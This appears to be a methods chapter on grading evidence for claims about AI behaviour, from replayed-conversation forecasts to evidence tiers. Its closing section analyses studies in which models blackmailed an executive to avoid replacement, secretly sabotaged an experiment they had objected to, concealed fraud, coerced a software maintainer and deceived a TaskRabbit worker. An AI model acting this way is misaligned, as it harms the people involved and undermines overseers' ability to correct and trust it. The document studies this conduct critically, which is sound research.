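Panels may sometimes be good guides to actual use, although these trials could give the opposite impression. Mondal and Bhardwaj's 28 cases might reinforce that impression, but they can't show how often benchmark results and usefulness agree, because the two diverged in each case. The best evidence that a panel can predict use comes from OpenAI's replay of logged ChatGPT conversations, in which a new model writes the next reply.

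Replaying real conversations avoids most of the problems with ordinary panels. The users' messages are as incomplete as they were originally, and the researchers sample conversations at random, so common situations appear more often than rare ones. The model also rarely shows signs of thinking it is in a test. All three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real conversations. The method mainly lacks feedback, because each replay stops after one reply.

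Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with the rates they later measured in use, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of reply | Previous model (GPT-5.2) in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
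|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across the nine kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI's panel of difficult prompts also covers, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.92 with the actual rates. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.88.

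Williams and colleagues also tested the forecasts against the assumption of no change. The replay was no better overall, coming closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was more useful when behaviour changed substantially. For GPT-5.4, it beat the assumption in 8 of the 11 cases in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the three releases, it predicted the direction of changes that large 84% of the time. For the disallowed content covered by both the replay and the panel of difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the panel.

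The final p-value of 0.047 also makes the comparison with that panel look more certain than it is. The team registered its original forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those did not significantly beat either alternative. It then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on April 20, before looking at the outcomes. These beat the difficult prompts with a p-value of 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse, which raised the p-value to 0.047. The team cautions against calling this final result confirmatory.

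The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates would have matched if the replay had reproduced the real conditions perfectly, but some were far apart. Most of the largest errors therefore came from differences in software and tools between the replay and real use. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

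Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems, and a replay can't risk letting an unreleased agent delete a customer's real files. The OpenAI team instead used a second model to imitate the tools' responses, with about 120,000 sessions from its own employees. A judge model was shown one real and one simulated session. When the imitator had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The analyst who worries about deleted files could use this approach, though a convincing simulation doesn't guarantee an accurate rate.

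A replay of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The team searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. It calculates that this search would reliably have found only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming it never misses a kind that appears at least ten times.

Researchers outside the company don't have its logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. The forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That may be enough for a rough early warning, at least for ordinary chats with OpenAI's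 models.

### Trials that finish after their models are out of date

Human trials are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its paper came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models while the participants were still working. A critic could reasonably argue that a benchmark result for a current model is more useful than a careful trial of a model that people have stopped using or its provider has retired. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* accepts that AI develops faster than traditional experiments can follow, and doesn't claim to solve the problem.

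One reply is that benchmark studies are often out of date too. In the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. A quick answer also has little value if it is wrong. Expert forecasts of the programming trial were available before its results, but they predicted a large time saving, and the trial measured a loss of time.

Some findings are about people and may still hold after the models are replaced. For example, programmers could keep overestimating how much AI helps them even after it starts to save them time. However, users also change. In METR's second trial, more of them had become unwilling to work without AI.

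Researchers can also design trials that go out of date more slowly. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the model version fixed, so that any effect can be attributed to a known system. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as they came out. Their result is therefore about access to the leading models of that summer, which is a less precise treatment but closer to what a real novice would have. Shorter trials would also help, and METR is considering short, intensive ones with higher pay. Replaying logged conversations can keep results even more current, because a company can repeat it before every release.

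An analyst can sometimes use a panel to judge whether an old trial still applies. In the laboratory trial, incorrect DNA sequences were one of the things that held participants back. If she gave the old and new models the same requests from the trial's chat logs and the new ones made far fewer of these errors, she would have good reason to doubt that the old result still holds. She would need another trial to find out how much better novices would do with the new models.

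The guidelines also include a sentence template for reporting results in a way that stays accurate after the model is no longer available. It states who took part, what they had access to, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. For METR's first trial, it would read roughly: "Among 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, permission to use AI tools increased the time per task by an estimated 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%), compared with no AI, between February and June 2025." Applying this result to other programmers or later tools requires further evidence, and the guidelines recommend that researchers say so.

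## Setting the evidence tier and wording the conclusion

A conclusion can state the participants, the model and the period correctly and still claim too much if its verb is too strong for the evidence. "We noticed", "we predicted" and "causes" need different amounts of evidence. An evidence tier is a class of study design that sets the strongest conclusion such a study may state. Medical researchers have graded evidence for decades, so it makes sense to start with their systems.

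### How GRADE rates evidence

The best-known system for rating evidence in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Raters give all the studies of one outcome, such as deaths within a year of a treatment, a single rating of high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.

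In GRADE, randomised trials start at high and observational studies start at low. Raters then go down one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. Each of the five reasons for rating down has a counterpart in studies of AI models.

| Reason to rate down | Example from medicine | Example from a study of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they were getting | The model saw the answers in training |
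| Inconsistency | Trials disagree for no clear reason | The result appears under one prompt and disappears under another |
| Indirectness | The trials enrolled younger patients than those who will take the drug | The researchers tested an old model, or used exam questions instead of real requests |
| Imprecision | Too few patients died to tell benefit from harm | The agent deleted files in only 6 of 200 sessions |
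| Publication bias | Companies didn't publish unfavourable trials | Twenty teams tried a change, and only the one with a good result published |

Raters can also rate evidence up, mainly for observational studies. They may do so if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have reduced the observed effect, so that the true effect is probably even larger.

Smoking shows why rating up is useful. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for decades, so the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer starts with a low rating. But heavy smokers get lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of non-smokers, and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes they smoke. GRADE normally allows raters to raise the rating two levels for an effect larger than fivefold, which brings this evidence to high.

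### When stored specimens can give top-level evidence

Simon and colleagues worked on a narrower problem that is more like the fixed-panel case. In 1996, a committee of the American Society of Clinical Oncology published a five-level scale for studies of tumour markers, with level I as the best. The scale placed every retrospective study at level II or lower. Simon and colleagues thought that some studies of stored tissue deserved level I, so they divided marker studies into four categories and revised the levels to match.

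| Category | Patients and specimens | Analysis plan | Level alone | Level after consistent validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A trial designed to test the marker, with specimens tested as it runs | Fixed in advance, with enough patients to answer the marker question | I | I |
| B | A trial designed for another question, with specimens stored and tested later | Written before anyone tests the specimens, though the trial is often too small for the marker question | II | I, after one or more further studies |
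| C | A registry that follows patients through ordinary care and stores their specimens | Written before anyone tests the specimens, but with no advance calculation of how many patients the study needs | III | II, after two or more further studies |
| D | Whatever specimens are available, with data from old patient records | No focused plan before testing | IV or V | IV or V |

Simon and colleagues thought that evidence at levels IV and V could never show that a marker is medically useful, and that category C studies would rarely justify a change in treatment, even at level II.

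A category B study can reach level I under four conditions:

1. Enough patients have usable tissue, and they represent the whole trial. Simon and colleagues suggest at least two-thirds of the patients, though they say that no minimum suits every case.
2. Good evidence shows that the test gives much the same result on stored tissue as on fresh tissue. The people running it don't see the clinical data.
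3. The researchers finish the analysis plan before they test any tissue. It covers one fully defined test, including any weights and cut-offs.
4. At least one similar study confirms the result with the same laboratory techniques, using tissue from a different trial.

The fourth condition is needed partly because several research groups may test different markers on tissue from the same trial. Some will find an effect by chance, as will some teams that share a public benchmark.

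The KRAS finding about colorectal cancer met this standard, but a similar finding about breast cancer didn't. Researchers tested nearly 1,500 stored specimens from a randomised trial of adding paclitaxel to chemotherapy. Patients whose tumours had oestrogen receptors but not the HER2 protein did not appear to benefit from the added drug. A separate trial with a similar design did not confirm this, so the evidence stayed at level II.

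An analyst with stored transcripts can adapt all four conditions. She needs transcripts from most of the sessions, a grader that works on stored logs and is blinded to the agent's version, a plan written before the grading, and a second panel. The two-thirds rule is too lenient for rare behaviour. In the earlier example, 200 of 220 sessions (91%) had transcripts, but the missing 20 could still have raised the number of sessions with deletions from 6 to 26.

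### Tiers that AI researchers have proposed

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, graded claims about groups of AI agents that play economic games or try to agree on a name. Some social scientists use such groups in place of human volunteers. Bin Tareaf ran twelve open-weight models more than 9,000 times in five kinds of experiment and sorted the findings into three tiers:

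- **Exploratory:** the finding holds in at least one model under the standard conditions.
- **Robust:** it also keeps its direction in at least 80% of the altered versions of the experiment, in at least three model families. It doesn't reverse when the payoffs change so that the well-known human result is no longer the profitable one.
- **Transferable:** it also matches the human results within a margin set in advance, and the transcripts are consistent with the mechanism that researchers found in people.

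The altered versions mattered a lot. One model cooperated 58 percentage points less often when Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions.

No finding was transferable, and the only robust one was that the agents settle on a shared name. The rest were exploratory, including the seemingly good finding that in eight of eleven models, the agents' first contributions to a shared fund matched those of people.

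Bin Tareaf publicly deposited an analysis plan about three hours before the first recorded run, but the plan did not include the tiers. Readers therefore can't rule out that the results influenced the thresholds. The one robust finding passed in three model families, the minimum required.

A second proposal links each level of evidence to particular wording. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) sets out seven levels for scientific claims that researchers make with the help of AI.

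| Level | Wording the evidence supports | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | AI proposed a possible mechanism | It is plausible and fits the literature |
| L1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational checks, including checks for leakage |
| L2 | This experiment supports it | A controlled experiment with statistics |
| L3 | Independent data support it | Another laboratory, group of patients or dataset |
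| L4 | The mechanism is stable under intervention | Experiments that change the supposed cause |
| L5 | The pattern holds across conditions, within stated limits | Replication in several contexts |
| L6 | The finding can support a drug, material or product | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, and outside validation |

If a claim is too strong for the evidence, the researcher can collect more evidence or weaken the claim. Li applies this to A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that many people credited with discovering 43 new materials. The evidence supported the narrower claim that A-Lab had made a set of target compounds by an automated process. Establishing whether the compounds were new required further checks against databases and by independent experts.

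Li also distinguishes the literal meaning of a sentence from what the paper's title, figures or press release lead people to believe. This is useful because an abstract can be accurate while the title implies much more.

Li's framework is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test whether it improves reporting. The order of the levels is also debatable, because a single well-run experiment can show that a prompt caused a change (L4) before anyone has repeated it (L3). Li acknowledges that evidence has several dimensions, such as causal identification and independence, and that each field would have to adapt the levels.

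Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Algen.AI, keep two of these dimensions apart in *AgentStripes*. They rate how well a released AI agent is built by checking 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and scoring each from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They separately record the evidence for each score, from documentation (E1) and code (E2) through the developer's own runs (E3) to independent testing (E5b). A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation therefore gets a 3 at E1.

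Combining the two ratings into one score partly undoes their separation. Documentation gets a credit of 0.50 and code usually gets 0.70. A strong safeguard that is only documented scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, while an adequate one in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. The documented safeguard scores slightly higher, although nobody has checked that it exists.

A separate limit on the final level works better. An agent can earn up to seven stripes, but it can't get more than two unless actual runs have demonstrated its main safety behaviours. Naik and colleagues applied this rating model to 30 public agents using only their code and documentation, so none could earn a third stripe. Seventeen got one stripe, one got two, and the researchers could not determine a level for the other twelve. They set the credits and thresholds by their own judgement and describe them as uncalibrated.

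No agreed standard seems to exist for grading the evidence behind claims about AI behaviour. These three proposals, all from 2026, grade different things and have no common scale. Naik and colleagues searched widely for earlier work, but they were looking for ways to rate agents rather than research claims.

### Four tiers for studies of fixed panels

The four tiers below were made for this reference by combining Simon and colleagues' rules about plans and replication with a fixed limit on wording. No journal or standards body has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether they work.

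| Tier | Study design | Strongest wording allowed | Wording ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers chose the analysis with the results in view | "On this panel we noticed X, which is worth testing" | "Confirms", "as expected", "tends to", or any forecast |
| 2 | They froze the plan before seeing results, on an existing panel | "On this panel we found X, as we had predicted" | "In general", "AI models do X", or any claim about later versions |
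| 3 | They applied a frozen plan to new items or later models, and at least one further test agreed | "X held again on new items of this kind", or "in the later models we tested" | "Users will see X", "all models do X" |
| 4 | They ran a prospective test in the setting where people use the system | "In this setting and period, X happened at this rate", or "the change had this effect" | "X will happen everywhere", "later versions will do the same" |

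If the panel is a random draw from a known population, such as all the agent's sessions in March, a tier 2 claim can cover that population too. At any tier, a claim that one thing caused another also requires that the researchers assigned the conditions.

Suppose the analyst with the 200 stored transcripts notices that most of the deletions happened when the disk was nearly full. The next table shows this idea at each of the four tiers, with invented numbers.

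| Tier | First draft | Rewritten to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A full disk makes the agent delete files." | "The agent deleted files in 5 of the 10 sessions with a nearly full disk and 1 of the other 190. We noticed this while reading the transcripts." |
| 2 | "The agent deletes files when the disk is full." | "We ran the same 200 tasks twice. The agent deleted files in 31 runs with a nearly full disk and 2 with an empty one, a difference we had predicted." |
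| 3 | "Coding agents can't cope with a full disk." | "We found the same difference on 200 new tasks and in the next two versions of this agent, using the same plan." |
| 4 | "Our fix protects users' files." | "In May, we randomly gave half of 4,000 customers a version that asks before deleting. They lost files in 0.2% of sessions, and the other half did in 0.9%." |

Tier 3 requires a further test, a rule taken from Simon and colleagues' category B. Under this rule, the Grok 4.20 run by Thomas and colleagues is tier 2 because it was their only confirmatory result. If they had also registered a second future model and its result had agreed, the claim could have reached tier 3.

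Tiers apply to individual claims, not whole papers. OpenAI's project to forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour from replayed conversations includes claims at three tiers. The original forecasts are at tier 4, because the team registered them before the release and compared them with actual use. Tier 2 is safer for the revised forecasts, because some of the conversations may already have existed when the team froze those forecasts. The final comparison with the panel of difficult prompts belongs at tier 1, because the team, rightly, corrected it after seeing the outcomes.

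### Rules for using the tiers

An evidence tier sets the strongest conclusion a study's design can support, but a well-designed study may still find very little. Although the randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory was carefully designed, its main result was too imprecise to show whether language models help or hinder. The researchers can report the range of possible effects, but the design doesn't justify concluding that language models make no difference.

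Flaws in the panel lower the ceiling. How far depends on what the researchers can repair:

- If a few items have wrong answer keys, and the researchers can find and correct them without looking at which model benefits, the tier can stay the same.
- If leakage or missing sessions could account for the result, tier 1 wording is the most they can use, even with a frozen plan.
- If the panel never tested the claim, no tier applies. A perfectly registered study with 500 prime numbers and no composites can't show that a model can identify primes, and the radiology pilot could not compare two prompts for Claude when it had sent neither of them.

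One authentic case that other people can check is enough to support an existence claim, so the claim doesn't need a tier. If the claim is that an agent deleted a file unasked, this means keeping the full transcript, the model's version and the instructions it had, and ruling out that somebody edited the record or that the user asked for the deletion. The analyst can then write "the agent has deleted a file unasked", but not "the agent deletes files unasked".

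A precise estimate doesn't raise the tier. If the analyst read 20,000 transcripts instead of 200, her margin of error would shrink to about a tenth, but a pattern she found by searching through them would still be at tier 1. Similarly, GRADE raters can lower a rating by a level for imprecision, but they can't raise it just because the interval is narrow.

The same ceiling should apply to the title, the abstract and any press release. Otherwise a result described as modest in the body of the paper can be presented as much larger in the only part most people read.

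### The case against hierarchies

Critics of evidence hierarchies argue that the name of a study's design is a poor guide to its accuracy. A careful observational study can be more accurate than a careless randomised trial. Readers who rely on the label may dismiss good evidence and stop looking for faults in studies with a higher-ranked design.

There are good examples of both mistakes. The old rule that put every retrospective study at level II or below would have undervalued the KRAS result. Conversely, METR randomly assigned conditions in its second trial with programmers, but its results probably still understate the benefit of AI because participants held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it.

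Bin Tareaf's study shows that depositing a plan in advance doesn't prevent a wrong explanation. In six models, groups of agents agreed on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could detect agreement. Bin Tareaf first concluded that the agents were recalling a known result instead of negotiating. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, groups in five of these models still agreed on a name but needed 75 to 129 interactions, so some negotiation was taking place. This check was not among the planned alterations, and Bin Tareaf thought of it only after examining the transcripts.

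The analyst's pattern about full disks is a harder case for the four tiers. It is at tier 1 because she noticed it while reading. But if deletions had nothing to do with the disk, the chance that at least 5 of the 6 would fall in the 10 sessions with a nearly full disk is about 1 in 1.7 million. Even if she had looked at 1,000 possible patterns, the chance of finding one this strong would be at most about 1 in 1,700, so it would be unreasonable for her to treat it as a coincidence.

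GRADE partly answers such objections by using the study design only to set a starting rating. Raters can then raise the rating for a strong effect, as with smoking, or lower it for a badly run trial. Newer GRADE guidance lets observational studies start with a high rating if raters use a detailed tool to assess their risk of bias. The design then affects the rating through the biases it allows, which is closer to what the critics want.

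But rating up and down requires judgement, and people may disagree. *AgentStripes* gives some idea of how much grades can vary, although its judges are language models. When Naik and colleagues had the same evidence judged again, 27 of 30 agents got the same level, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw a different selection of files. A grade can therefore be consistent when the same evidence is judged again and still depend heavily on which evidence the raters saw.

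Under the four tiers, evidence can be rated down but not up. This is stricter than GRADE, but it usually matters less in AI research than in medicine because experiments are easier to run. The analyst can run 200 tasks with a full disk in an afternoon, whereas nobody could run a randomised trial of smoking. If the pattern is real, she will soon have tier 2 evidence. She may also learn something the calculation can't show, for example that all ten sessions came from one customer with an unusual set-up.

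The strictness is a bigger drawback when a new test would be slow, expensive or dangerous, as it might be for rare accidents in real use. The analyst can then report the cases as existence claims and give the numbers that make chance an unlikely explanation, and people can decide to act on that tier 1 evidence. A company doesn't have to wait for tier 3 before it makes an agent ask permission to delete files, because a mistaken warning does much less harm than a lost project. The tier limits what the analyst may write about the agent, and other people still have to weigh the downsides of acting.

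### How often claims go further than the evidence

Two papers from 2026 tried to measure how often researchers claim too much. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) audited 177 studies of medical prediction models that combine several sources of data, such as a scan and blood tests. Of these, 81 came from an earlier review and 96 from a random sample of newer papers.

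None of the 177 studies tested its model prospectively. Sixteen recruited patients prospectively but made their predictions afterwards. Still, 84.0% of the older studies and an estimated 87.7% of the newer ones claimed that the model could be clinically useful or would improve care.

Most of these papers claimed only that the model "may" or "could" support decisions, which is hard to disprove, so the figures don't mean that more than 80% of the papers made false claims. The clearer problem is the smaller group of papers that claimed the model would improve care or patients' outcomes. They made up 3.7% of the older studies and an estimated 13.7% of the newer ones, though the increase was no longer statistically significant when Feng allowed for relevant papers missing from the database.

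The claims also depended little on the evidence. Among studies with no prospective test and no analysis of whether the model would lead to better decisions, 83.6% of the older ones and an estimated 85.9% of the newer ones still claimed usefulness or improved care. These rates were almost the same as among all the studies.

Additional evidence may even have encouraged stronger claims than that evidence could support. Some studies included a decision-curve analysis, which uses existing data to estimate whether acting on a model's predictions would do more good than harm. An estimated 32.2% of these studies claimed improved care, compared with 6.5% of those without the analysis. Such an analysis can show that a model might help, but it doesn't measure what happens to patients. Feng labels this comparison exploratory, so under the four tiers it counts as a pattern worth testing.

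The other paper is about benchmarks. In machine learning, "state of the art" usually means that a model has the best average score on some set of tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers also expect the lead to be reasonably large, the model to win on most tasks, and the ranking to survive small changes to the benchmark.

Oh turned these expectations into three tests and applied them to pairs of models from the top 20 on each of ten public leaderboards. To pass, the leading model had to:

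- have an average lead of more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead from task to task;
- win on more than 60% of the tasks;
- keep its lead unless someone removed more than 20% of the tasks.

A model can have the best average and fail all three. Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. A's average lead is (12 − 9)/10, or 0.3 points. The standard deviation of the ten differences is about 4.1 points, so the lead is only 0.07 standard deviations. A wins on only 10% of the tasks, a single task, and removing that task puts B ahead.

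In more than half of the comparisons, the leading model failed at least one test. Failures were especially common among the top 10 models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, and a claim to be state of the art depends on comparisons between top models. The failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57, which is another reason not to assume that a large benchmark supports a strong conclusion.

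The "more than half" figure depends partly on the choice of tests, since a model has to pass all three and Oh set the thresholds by convention. On MMLU, the overall failure rate stayed above 30% whichever threshold Oh varied. The figure also describes pairs of models on leaderboards, so it doesn't measure how many published claims were wrong. It shows that the average score alone is often not enough to support a claim of "state of the art" in its usual sense.

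Both papers propose changes in wording that need no new experiments. Feng suggests that journals ask authors who claim clinical usefulness to name the level of evidence they reached, and that journals accept claims of improved care only from studies that measured care or outcomes. Oh wants conferences and journals to set norms for matching claims to evidence, because a single author who writes more carefully can't change what everyone else does. That author may be at a disadvantage, since "ranks first on average" sounds weaker than "state of the art" even when both describe the same result.

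Reviewers could apply such a rule without rerunning anything, by asking authors to state a tier next to each main claim and then comparing that tier with the verb in the abstract. For model A in the example, "state of the art" would become "has the highest average on these ten tasks, because of a large lead on one of them".

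## A worked assessment: claims about harmful behaviour by AI agents

Two well-known bodies of evidence about harmful AI agents show how the tiers work. One is a set of tests in which models blackmailed a fictional executive. The other is an investigation of agents that broke into a real company's systems during a test.

### Blackmail in invented scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies through a small set of invented scenarios. In the best-known one, the model handles email for a fictional company and reads that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan, although nobody had told them to. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did this in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

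Anthropic also varied the scenario to test what caused the harmful behaviour. When the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's, the behaviour disappeared. This was an experimental comparison, so it supports a causal claim about these scenarios.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress with newer models on the original blackmail tests. But those scenarios have been public for over a year, and a model can learn to handle a familiar scenario without becoming safer in others.

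Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for failures in new simulations. They found models that secretly changed code, helped a user conceal fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, a team has decided to run an experiment despite an AI research agent's objection. Another model acted out the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 classified the results. The table shows five of the 12, with intervals calculated from the counts.

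| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered but told the team | 95% interval for secret sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 34% to 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0% to 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0% to 16% |

### What the scenarios support

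The claim that **the behaviour can occur** needs only one authentic transcript as evidence, even from a contrived scenario, provided nobody instructed the model to make the threat. A careful version would be: "In an invented scenario, some 2025 models threatened an executive to avoid replacement, without being instructed to do so."

**The behaviour occurs at a given rate.** If Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 90% to 98%. That interval applies only to reruns of this scenario. Because the scenario is a single item, applying the interval to similar scenarios would be Clark's fallacy.

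The researchers also built the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so any pattern in the results stays at tier 1. They can write "Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of this scenario", but not "Claude Opus 4 resorts to blackmail 96% of the time".

**Some models behaved worse than others.** The gap between 96 and 80 runs out of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 80 and 79 is too small to show a difference. In the newer scenario, there was also a clear difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 cases of secret sabotage, and GPT-5.5, with none. Each of these differences comes from a single scenario, and another scenario could reverse them.

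Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They developed the sabotage scenario by testing and revising it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find a version that would provoke it to sabotage. Panels built from one model's failures have the same bias. A report can say that "Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged this experiment more often than GPT-5.5 did", but readers can't infer from this that GPT-5.5 is the safer model.

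**Models are disposed to harmful behaviour.** Some evidence supports this claim for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also sabotaged work in other simulations, including one where it was a cybersecurity agent. But Lynch and colleagues picked those cases because they were striking.

In their fraud scenario, a company founder asks GPT-5.5 to send investors notices with a figure that leaves out a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model sent the notices and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it refused to send them. In a third, it sent them, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors without telling the founder. The three runs are hard to describe as one tendency, unless it is a tendency to act on whichever consideration stands out.

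In a more systematic test, Blandfort and Pawar included agentic misalignment among their nine behavioural tests and tried each model on freshly written practice scenarios. The results had a correlation of 0.56 with the rates in the real test, so a model's behaviour in the practice scenarios helped to predict which conditions would produce more harm in the real one. Asking the models directly gave a correlation of only 0.19. However, the average correlation for practice scenarios across all nine tests was just 0.14, so the 0.56 could be partly luck. It also measures how well practice scenarios predict which situations are riskier for a given model, not whether the model is harmful in general.

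At tier 1, the researchers can write, "Several models took harmful actions in more than one of our scenarios, and a stable tendency is one explanation worth testing." They can't yet call the models "manipulative" or "power-seeking".

The scenarios can't establish that the harmful behaviour is likely in real use, because nobody knows how often deployed agents meet similar situations. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too little data to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

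According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and synthetic demonstrations when it assessed risk. It drew on incidents from companies' public and private reports, and on cases of cheating in its own tests. Incidents are better evidence that a behaviour occurs outside constructed scenarios, but they don't give a rate either unless someone also knows how many sessions had no incident.

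Lynch and colleagues mention one such incident. A volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a code change from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. If the records confirm that no person told the agent to do this, the case shows that an agent in real use has tried to coerce someone. Even then, the strongest justified wording is "this has happened at least once", because "likely" would need tier 4 evidence, which doesn't exist.

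### The comparison with research on talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises this whole line of work. It discusses "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, and compares studies of it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

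Those attempts produced exciting anecdotes. The chimpanzee Washoe, on first seeing a swan, made the signs for "water" and "bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they hadn't calculated how often such combinations would occur by chance. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, who mostly repeated signs until he got food or a tickle.

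Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. A famous example is OpenAI's account of GPT-4 pretending to be blind to persuade a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't check what hints the model received.

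They also object that many studies have no falsifiable hypothesis. A study may report that a model "sometimes" departs from perfect behaviour, but random errors alone would produce some departures. A paper on models that cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when they might have been bad moves.

Even studies with a control condition can test the wrong hypothesis. In work on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers compared a model instructed to answer dangerous questions incorrectly with one instructed to answer them correctly. The result is consistent with models simply following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison for studies in which a model gets conflicting instructions about shutting down. Researchers could tell the model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If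 it wavers as much over desserts as over shutdown, the shutdown result is not evidence of a wish to survive.

They apply a similar criticism to the blackmail study. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The model may also have been playing a role, in which case its behaviour in the scenario wouldn't show how it behaves outside that role.

### How well the criticism holds up

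The criticism is strongest against claims about dispositions and real use, which the blackmail study would need less contrived scenarios to support. It is weaker on control conditions, because Anthropic did test versions without the threat or the conflict. Those tests show that the threat and the conflict affect the model's behaviour, but not whether a model with an easy, legitimate way to object would still choose blackmail.

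The best reply is that a single example is enough for some safety decisions. Developers often test a model to find exceptions to a claim such as "it always follows our rules". One clear violation refutes that claim, however strange the scenario, and a control group wouldn't change that. If a company had planned to give an agent unsupervised access to staff email because it believed the agent would never misuse private information, one blackmail transcript would be a good reason to reconsider.

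The same reply doesn't work for claims about propensity. A researcher can make a model do almost anything by asking, so a harmful act shows little about the model's own tendencies unless she compares it with a suitable control. The reply partly works for claims about capability. A model is unlikely to carry out a long and effective plan by accident, but people can mistake a series of errors for a plan.

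Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can point to worst cases, but argue that researchers still need to establish whether the behaviour repeats. In their analogy, when a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, someone has to watch more points to find out whether she is cheating or made a mistake. This is a good objection to the TaskRabbit story, but a weak one to a behaviour that appeared in 96 of 100 runs, where the open question is whether it appears in other scenarios.

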